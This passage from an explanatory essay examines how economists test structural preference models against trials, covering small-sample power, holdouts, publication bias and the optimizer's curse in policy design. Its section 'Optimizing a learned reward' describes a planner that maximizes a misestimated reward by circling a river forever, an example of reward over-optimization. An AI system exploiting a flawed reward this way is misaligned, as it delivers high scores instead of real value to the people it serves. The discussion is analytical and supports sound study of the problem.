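The review covers work that combines models with trials or reforms, so its 50% testing rate is probably higher than the rate for preference models in general. Tran and colleagues credited none of their 12 representative route-choice and mobility studies with forecasting behavior after a real closure or toll. But some tests are missing from the list. Galiani and Pantano describe a 2011 study in which Misra and Nair modeled the effort of a firm's salespeople and recommended a new pay contract. The firm adopted it, so Misra and Nair could compare the forecast response with the actual one.

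### What a wide interval lets through

Suppose a trial measures an effect of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 3. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 10.9, so the trial can't reject a model that forecasts no effect or one that forecasts an effect of 10 points, twice the measured one.

If the true effect is 5 and a model forecasts 10, a trial of this size will reject the model only 38% of the time. Out of twelve models that all forecast double the true effect, about seven would pass, the same as the number of favorable verdicts in the review. We can't infer from this match how accurate the reviewed models are, but when trials are this small, seven passes out of twelve could occur even if every model were this wrong. To reject the forecast of 10 in 80% of trials, the researchers would need a standard error of about 1.8, which takes nearly three times as many participants.

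The sample sizes in the review fit this concern. Choi's models failed in trials with thousands of people, while the forecasts that passed in Boston and Mozambique were tested on samples of fewer than 600. Choi's models may have been worse, but the smaller samples were also much less likely to reveal a bad forecast.

Uncertainty in the forecast makes passing even easier. If the forecast of 10 has a standard error of 4, the standard error of the gap between forecast and measurement is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The gap is also 5, so it is only one standard error, which is far from significant. Finding that forecast and outcome are "not statistically different" is therefore easier when the model's forecasts are imprecise or the sample is small.

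A more informative measure is how wrong the forecast could still be. A forecast of 5 would match this trial's estimate exactly, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to 10.9, so the researcher can claim only that the forecast is accurate to within about 6 points.

### Second tries and missing failures

A modeler whose first forecast misses can change the model and try again. If eight versions of a model give forecasts spread evenly from 1 to 13 days of attendance a month, one of them will be within a day of any true figure in that range. Duflo and colleagues' eight versions covered almost the same range, less evenly, and the best of them matched the control group. Readers can see this spread because all eight were reported, but they can't when a paper contains only the final version.

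Todd and Wolpin write that, in their experience, researchers often choose a model by intensively checking its fit and adjusting it. They suspect that this is widespread, and they see no clear way to measure how much of it has happened. They tell researchers who use a holdout not to look at it while developing the model. Even then, a modeler may already know the result of a published trial, as with PROGRESA.

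Published counts also miss tests that nobody wrote up. Suppose 18 teams each test a model and half of the models fail. If all nine successes are published but only three of the failures are, a reader would see nine passes in 12 papers and conclude that 75% of models pass, when the true rate is 50%. Nobody can tell from the published papers how many failures went unreported, so this example only illustrates how few missing papers could distort the pass rate.

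The reviewers also had a stake in the result, as Wolpin co-wrote two of the twelve studies and Todd one of them. They still report Choi's failure plainly and argue that failures are valuable because they guide later work.

Researchers also tend to excuse failures more readily than they discount passes. Galiani and Pantano point out that when a model mispredicts behavior in another place or period, that is not necessarily evidence against it, because people there may have different tastes or something else may have changed. That is reasonable, but the same differences could also make a flawed model's forecast come out right, so a pass outside a randomized trial should count for less too.

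### How much data to hold back

The case for a holdout is not obvious, because it keeps the modeler from using some of the data. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, start from an ideal Bayesian, who gives each model a starting probability and updates it according to how probable the observed data are under that model. Her forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities. Any other forecast has a larger expected squared error, and the excess is the square of its distance from hers. Setting data aside can therefore only make her forecast less accurate.

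Her method also penalizes flexible models without a holdout. Suppose 54 of 100 commuters take the highway. A model that treats every count from 0 to 100 as equally likely gives this result a probability of about 1%. A model that gives each commuter a 60% chance of taking the highway gives it 3.8%, so her method ranks the second model higher even though its forecast was 6 points off.

This works only if modelers commit to their predictions before they see the data. An analyst who first sees that the count is 54 commuters can then present a model that predicts exactly 54%, and report that it gives that count a probability of 8.0%. If the Bayesian gives this model and the 60% model equal starting probabilities, the tuned model ends up with a probability of 68%.

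Schorfheide and Wolpin illustrate this problem with an imaginary policymaker who rewards two modelers for fit. She has run a trial of a school subsidy and wants to forecast the effect of a subsidy twice as large. Each model ties the effect of the subsidy to the effect of some family characteristic, much as the PROGRESA model tied it to children's wages. If the modelers have all the data, each can improve the reported fit by dropping that restriction and fitting the subsidy's effect directly to the trial. Both then report roughly the difference between the treatment and control groups, which the policymaker could have calculated without hiring them.

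If she holds back some of the outcomes, each modeler must state how probable different results of the trial are. She pays him according to the logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual result, so he expects to score highest by reporting what he believes. For example, a modeler who believes an outcome has a 70% chance expects a score of −0.61 if he reports 70%, but −0.76 if he reports 90%. After ranking the models, she releases the remaining data and the modelers refit their models, so the final estimates still use the whole sample.

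In simulated trials with 500 treated and 500 untreated people, the policymaker's forecasts were much worse without a holdout than with one. They were best when she held back one whole group, which is half the sample. When she gave modelers an equal mix of both groups instead, holding back about 70% of the sample worked best, but her forecasts were still worse than when she held back one whole group. Modelers who receive too little data estimate their models imprecisely, and the policymaker can't distinguish good models from bad ones with a small holdout.

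Even the best design picked the same model as a Bayesian with all the data in just under 65% of simulated samples, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When the subsidy had a very large effect, the figure was close to 100%. The exact numbers depend on the setup, which uses two simple linear models, but the example suggests that a single honest holdout test of a modest effect is weak evidence about which of two models is better.

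The argument also assumes that modelers behave as if they had never seen the holdout. Schorfheide and Wolpin know of no actual policymaker who has used a holdout to choose between models. In the trials they discuss, the researchers had all the data and chose what to hold out, so nobody enforced the rule that gives modelers a reason to be honest.

### The dispute with experimental economists

Some economists doubt that these models are worth building when a trial can measure a policy's effect directly. Todd and Wolpin trace part of this skepticism to a 1986 study by Lalonde. He replaced the control group in a randomized trial of a job training program with people from national surveys, to see whether standard statistical methods would still find the right effect. The methods' estimates differed widely from one another and from the trial's. These methods were not preference models, but the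 result helped turn many economists toward trials and natural experiments. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called this change a "credibility revolution" in 2010.

Later work on the same training program is a reason to be cautious about counting passes. Dehejia and Wahba found that matching trainees with similar people outside the program came close to the trial's result. Smith and Todd then showed that this success depended heavily on which people the researchers included in the sample.

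Galiani and Pantano, drawing partly on Angrist and Pischke, list several complaints about structural models. The estimates often depend on assuming that a variable affects one thing but not another, such as education affecting wages but not people's taste for work, and early studies seldom defended such assumptions at length. Forecasts beyond the range of the data depend on the formulas the researcher picked. The models also take so long to program and run that researchers rarely check how much the results change when they alter a detail. Angrist and Pischke want structural estimates to agree with estimates that rest on weaker assumptions, which is close to asking for the tests counted here.

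In *A Structural Perspective on the Experimentalist School*, published in the same journal issue as Angrist and Pischke's paper, Keane (2010) objected to the "false sense of certainty" he saw in experimental work. He argued that conclusions from data always depend on assumptions, and that experiments don't remove the need for theory. He held up marketing as an example for economists because structural models dominate there and researchers strongly emphasize external validation. That emphasis helps only if the validation data come from changed conditions, as the ice cream kiosk example showed.

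The twelve tests can't settle this dispute, because they mostly compare a model's predictions with the outcome and not with a forecast made without the model. An experimentalist could assume no change, or carry over the effect measured in the nearest earlier trial. Of the twelve descriptions in the review, only that of the Texas study mentions a purely statistical alternative. Where such comparisons are possible, the results vary. A forecast of no change was more accurate than Duflo and colleagues' model when Seva Mandir altered its pay rule, but far less accurate than the retirement models when the Fortune 500 company offered its bonus.

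### Putting forecasts on record

Pathak and Shi put their Boston forecasts on record in advance to guard against tuning and hearsay. A modeler who does this can also fit the model to all the data available at the time, so the Bayesian's objection to holdouts no longer applies. The review doesn't describe a forecast put on record in advance for any of its twelve tests.

Arcidiacono and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to data that already existed. According to Galiani and Pantano, the team estimated a model without seeing the validation data and committed to it in a first paper, planning to look at those data afterward and report the model's fit in a second paper.

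Galiani and Pantano doubt that academic researchers could generally withhold validation data from others, who need it to replicate published work. A paper that reports a failed forecast also has to document the failure, and later models may fit the same data because their builders learned from it. A holdout therefore gives a clean test only once, and testing a revised model takes a new trial or reform. The prediction competitions in psychology avoid this problem by collecting new choices.

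Publishing forecasts in advance doesn't make a small trial more informative, and it corrects the count only if people can find the forecasts that failed. If a team records ten forecasts and writes papers about only the three that came true, the journals will be as misleading as before, but a reader who checks the records can find the other seven.

It also helps to record beforehand what would count as a miss. Suppose a modeler decides to count any gap over 3 points as a miss, and the trial will have a standard error of 3 points. Even a perfect forecast would then miss about a third of the time. She can calculate this before the trial begins, when there may still be time to recruit more people.

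## Using a validated model to optimize far beyond the tested conditions

A trial with a recorded forecast tests one policy, but officials often want the best of hundreds, most of which nobody will ever try. An analyst whose model has passed a test can simulate all of them and recommend the one with the highest score. The reliability of that recommendation depends on how far the policy is from the tested one and how many other models would have passed the same test.

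### The case for relying on the model

Trials are expensive, so most test a single design. Todd and Wolpin point out that such a trial is typically uninformative about the costs and benefits of other designs. A government considering paying half as much, or paying only older children, has to extrapolate. A structural model gives it a basis for doing so if the model describes families' preferences correctly.

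An official who refuses to use a model still extrapolates, for example by assuming that doubling a subsidy will double its effect. For moderate changes, an elaborate model may hardly improve on that assumption. In Todd and Wolpin's PROGRESA simulations, the original subsidy added 0.54 years of schooling per girl by age 16, and doubling it added another 0.47 years. The straight-line assumption would have predicted another 0.54, a difference of less than a month of school.

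A behavioral model is more useful for policies unlike those tested in the trial, because the trial's results alone cannot rank them. Todd and Wolpin simulated two such policies. In their simulations, paying families 5,000 pesos a year with no attendance requirement raised schooling by only about a fifth as much as the original subsidy, at roughly ten times the cost per family. Building a junior secondary school in every village without one added 0.1 years of schooling or less.

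### Two curves through one trial

Suppose 70% of a region's poor teenagers attend school without a subsidy, and a trial finds that 80% attend when their families receive 100 pesos a month. Two formulas for attendance at a subsidy of s pesos fit both figures:

$$A_{\text{line}}(s) = 70 + 0.1\,s, \qquad A_{\text{curve}}(s) = 70 + 20\,\big(1 - e^{-s/144}\big).$$

At 300 pesos, the line predicts that 100% will attend and the curve predicts 87.5%. Attendance on the curve never passes 90%, perhaps because a tenth of the families live too far from a school. A second trial at 50 pesos would hardly help distinguish the two, because the line predicts 75.0% attendance and the curve 75.9%. The researchers would need about 19,000 subsidized children to detect that difference reliably.

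The ministry now wants to find the subsidy with the highest net benefit. It values a month of one child's schooling at 1,300 pesos and pays s pesos to every child who attends, so the net benefit per child is (1,300 − s) times the attendance rate. The table shows the gain in net benefit compared with paying nothing.

| Monthly subsidy | Attendance, line | Attendance, curve | Gain per child, line | Gain per child, curve |
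|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pesos | 80% | 80% | 50 pesos | 50 pesos |
| 150 pesos | 85% | 83% | 68 pesos | 44 pesos |
| 200 pesos | 90% | 85% | 80 pesos | 25 pesos |
| 300 pesos | 100% | 87.5% | 90 pesos | −35 pesos |

The line fitted the trial perfectly, but an analyst who uses it recommends 300 pesos, the subsidy with the highest gain under that formula. If the curve is right, 300 pesos is worse than no subsidy, and the best subsidy is about 105 pesos, almost exactly the amount tested.

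### Why optimizing finds the errors

In a changed-conditions test, the conditions come from outside the model, as when a government sets a subsidy or a builder moves corridors. When an analyst optimizes, the model's own scores determine the conditions. A policy can rank first because it is good or because the model scores it too high, so the top-ranked policy is more likely than others to be overrated.

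The forecast for the highest-scoring design will be too high on average, even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose ten designs are each worth 50 pesos per child, and the model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 20 pesos. The highest of the ten scores will average 81 pesos. If the analyst simulates 100 such designs, the highest score will average 100 pesos, but the chosen design will still deliver 50. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. When the designs differ in value, picking the highest score is still better than picking at random, but the forecast will still be too high on average.

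Systematic errors do more damage because they can grow in the direction the optimizer moves. For example, the ice cream kiosk's biased demand line was exact at the usual prices but badly wrong at the recommended price.

### Moving PROGRESA's money to older children

Todd and Wolpin simulated a version of the Mexican program that dropped the payments for grades 3 to 5 and paid only from sixth grade on. The cost per family fell from about 26,000 pesos to under 16,000, but the gain in schooling also shrank, by about 30% for girls and 33% for boys, even though most children in the trial villages finished fifth grade without the payments.

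In the model, ending the early payments reduced the gain only in families with more than one child, because a payment for a younger child raises the family's income and makes the parents less dependent on an older child's wages. Families with two children lost 12.5% of the gain, those with four lost 29%, and those with five or more lost about 35%.

Todd and Wolpin then raised the remaining payments by 43%, which brought the cost back to its original level. This schedule increased the original gain in schooling by about a quarter, adding 0.14 years for girls and 0.11 for boys. More children finished ninth grade, but very slightly more left with less than six years of school.

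The redesign directs the money to children who had finished sixth grade but were behind, the group for which the model did worst in the holdout test. Those errors may have been due to chance, but the test provides little evidence that the model is accurate for these children, on whom the extra gain depends. A similar overprediction in the redesigned program could account for much of that gain.

A second simulated policy, further from the data, paid a family 30,000 pesos when a child graduated from ninth grade. That is about two and a half years of the parents' average income and more than three times a working 15-year-old's annual earnings. No child's wage in the data is low enough to mimic such a payment, so the forecast depends on the chosen utility formula, which is almost linear in money, and on the assumption that parents plan years ahead. In the simulation, the bonus raised ninth-grade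 completion by about ten percentage points. However, it raised average schooling by less than the original subsidy did and cost about 50% more.

Attanasio and colleagues used their model of the same program to simulate a budget-neutral shift of grants to higher grades. The program's effect on older boys' enrollment almost doubled, and younger children's enrollment didn't change. This improvement is much larger than the quarter in Todd and Wolpin's simulation. The outcomes differ, since one is enrollment at particular ages and the other is total years of schooling, but the models also differ in ways that matter for this policy. Attanasio and colleagues model each child's schooling separately, so a younger child's lost payment cannot push an older sibling into work. And if a peso of grant affects schooling more than a peso of lost wages, as they estimate, Todd and Wolpin's model probably understates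 the benefit of larger grants for teenagers.

The Attanasio model predicted an average effect of 4.7 percentage points, close to the 5 points measured in the trial. But it had been fitted to that trial, and it missed a peak of about 14 points at age 14, which it offset by predicting larger effects at neighboring ages. A redesign that moves money between ages depends on getting this age pattern right. Attanasio and colleagues also warn that their model leaves out nutrition and other effects on young children, and that the redesign would send less of the money to families whose children drop out anyway.

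Both models predict a gain from the shift despite their different assumptions, which is some evidence for it. However, an official could have guessed the direction from enrollment figures alone, because nearly all the younger children were already in school. The models added estimates of the size of the gain, which differ, and a warning about siblings, which could come from only one of the models.

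### What Mexico tried later

The program had weaker effects when the government extended it to towns in 2002 and 2003. *Improving The Education Component Of Conditional Cash Transfers In Urban Settings* (Attanasio, Meghir and colleagues, 2008) suggests this was probably because the grants were smaller relative to what children could earn. Working children aged 13 to 15 in the program's urban neighborhoods earned an average of 885 pesos a month, while the grants for lower secondary school were worth 270 to 345 pesos. In the villages, the grants had been between half and two-thirds of a child's full-time wage. Only about half of eligible urban families took part.

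In their simulations for the towns, moving the money to secondary school and above raised the program's peak effect on enrollment from 7.5% to 9%. Giving all of it to upper secondary students, roughly ages 15 to 18, raised participation at that level by up to 19%. But they cautioned that effects are very hard to carry over from one place to another. Even in the original rural trial, three of the seven states accounted for most of the effect on enrollment, so they proposed piloting the new schedules.

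In a milder version that began in 2009, new families in 263 urban localities received no grants for primary school and larger ones for middle and high school. *Do Larger School Grants Improve Educational Attainment?* set out to measure the effects by comparing changes in these localities with changes elsewhere. It puts the increase in the grants at 25%, while the completed analysis gives 27% for girls and 30% for boys. Fewer students with the larger grants dropped out of middle school, and girls were 39% and boys 41% more likely to graduate from high school on time. Each 1% increase in the grants was therefore associated with a rise of about 1.4% in the likelihood of graduating on time.

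The result is consistent with the models' prediction that larger grants benefit teenagers, but it doesn't test the size of the simulated effects, because the simulations forecast enrollment and the study measured graduation. The government also didn't choose the localities by lottery. The comparison follows older students, so it can't show how losing the primary grants affected younger children.

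Another Mexican scholarship, PROBEMS, paid poor students in upper secondary school, the level with the largest response in the simulation for the towns. But De Hoyos, Attanasio and Meghir (2019), in *Targeting High School Scholarships to the Poor*, evaluated it with a randomized trial and found no average effect on graduation rates. The two programs had different recipients and rules, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, an analyst who used the response to money estimated in one program to optimize the other would have been badly wrong.

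### Pay plans for teachers and salespeople

Duflo and colleagues used their model of the Indian teachers to find a pay schedule that cut costs by 22% in simulation. No trial seems to have tested it. The model had greatly overestimated the response to Seva Mandir's new pay rule in 2006, so the simulated savings could easily be too large.

Misra and Nair's 2011 study of sales pay went from simulation to practice. They had three years of sales and pay records for 87 salespeople at an American contact lens maker that used quotas in its pay plan. Quotas give salespeople reasons to time their effort. A salesperson who has earned her full bonus for the quarter gains by saving her next order for the following quarter. She also gains by holding back if strong sales would lead the firm to raise her next target. Misra and Nair estimated how salespeople traded effort against pay, then simulated other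 contracts.

The simulations favored dropping the quotas. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), Misra and Nair worked out the new plan with the company's managers, and it took effect at the start of 2009. Revenue rose 9%, about $12 million a year, and Misra and Nair report that behavior and output changed as the model had predicted.

This is the strongest case here for optimizing with a preference model, because the recommended contract had no precedent in the data and did well. It probably helped that economic theory gave an independent reason to expect gains from removing quotas, and that managers helped design the contract, so the firm didn't simply adopt whichever one scored highest. The 9% is harder to interpret than a trial result because, unless some salespeople stayed on the old plan, it includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2009, a recession year.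 Firms are also more likely to let researchers publish results when a new pay plan works.

A pay plan can also change who works for the firm, which a model fitted to the current staff can't predict. *The Comprehensive Effects of Sales Force Management* adds hiring, dismissal and training to this kind of model, and compares the model's forecasts with outcomes in the field.

### Optimizing a learned reward

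Machine-learning researchers often estimate a reward function to optimize it. A system that plans long sequences of actions may compare millions of them, so the optimizer's curse is more severe than in a choice among ten school subsidies.

Suppose an analyst finds that drivers choose riverside roads slightly more often than travel time would justify. She keeps the commuter's weight of −0.1 per minute and adds a bonus of 0.12 for each minute spent by the river. No recorded trip has more than five riverside minutes, so the bonus adds at most 0.6 to the score of any recorded trip, and the model predicts drivers' choices well. A company then uses the same reward to plan trips. Each riverside minute has a net value of 0.02, so circling by the river for three hours adds 3.6 to a trip's score, and the highest-scoring plan is to keep circling and never arrive.

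The weight was about right for a few minutes of pleasant scenery, the only range in which forecasts of ordinary trips use it, but the planner applies it to 180 minutes. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. As optimization gets stronger, the estimated reward keeps rising, while the actual value to people rises at first and then levels off or falls. If the curve is right, the school subsidy shows the same pattern. As the subsidy increases from 100 to 300 pesos, the gain predicted by the line rises from 50 to 90, while the actual gain falls from 50 to −35. Goodhart's law is a more general warning that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

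More records of ordinary trips would not correct the riverside weight, because none of those trips include long stretches by the river. Skalse and colleagues' results on ambiguity imply that some such errors are always possible when the environment changes, and simulations by Villin and colleagues show how serious they can be.

### Cautious optimization

An analyst can limit the search to conditions near those observed. For the school subsidy, she might cap the amount at 150 pesos, where the two formulas' predictions differ by only about 2 points. She gives up some of the possible gain if the line is right, but still gains 44 pesos per child if the curve is right.

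How close a proposed policy is to the tested conditions depends on the variation that identifies the model, which for PROGRESA was the variation in children's wages. One way to check, based on Todd and Wolpin's matching method, is to look for unsubsidized families whose income and wage offers are equivalent to those under the proposed subsidy. If the data contain few such families, as would have been the case for the graduation bonus, the forecast comes mostly from the model's functional form.

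Another approach is to optimize against the worst plausible model. For each subsidy, the analyst finds the lowest gain predicted by any formula that fits the data, then picks the subsidy whose lowest gain is highest. With the line and the curve, this subsidy is about 105 pesos. With a learned reward, the analyst scores each behavior by the least favorable reward function that still fits the records, then chooses the behavior with the highest score.

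The recommended subsidy depends heavily on which formulas the analyst considers plausible. If she adds a third formula, in which attendance stays at 80% however much the subsidy rises above 100 pesos, the method recommends 100 pesos. With a long enough list of formulas, it will nearly always recommend a subsidy the government has already tried. An analyst who instead considers the line and the curve equally likely and maximizes the average gain would choose about 155 pesos, accepting some risk in return for a higher expected gain.

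The ministry can also raise the subsidy in steps and test again after each one. Smaller steps are safer for the participants, but they make the two forecasts harder to tell apart. If the lottery assigns children individually, a trial at 200 pesos needs about 300 subsidized children to distinguish the line's forecast of 90% attendance from the curve's 85%. A trial at 150 pesos needs about 2,400 because the forecasts are closer together.

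If the curve is right, the trial costs the ministry 25 pesos per child per month in lost benefit compared with the 100-peso subsidy, or 7,500 pesos a month for its 300 children. Introducing the 300-peso subsidy at once for 100,000 children would lose 85 pesos per child, or 8.5 million pesos a month. After the trial, the analyst refits the model, searches again and tests the new recommendation on new children, because the forecast for any recommended policy is probably too high.

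This works less well for policies whose effects take decades to appear, such as pension rules. A short trial can also mislead, because families may respond differently to a temporary subsidy than to a permanent one, as firms do in Lucas's example of an investment tax credit. And a trial that subsidizes a few children per village won't change the wages of the other children. Attanasio and colleagues found that PROGRESA raised child wages by about 6%, which they could measure because the government had assigned whole villages to the program. A ministry that plans to extend a policy to everyone would therefore need at least one step in which entire villages or towns receive it.
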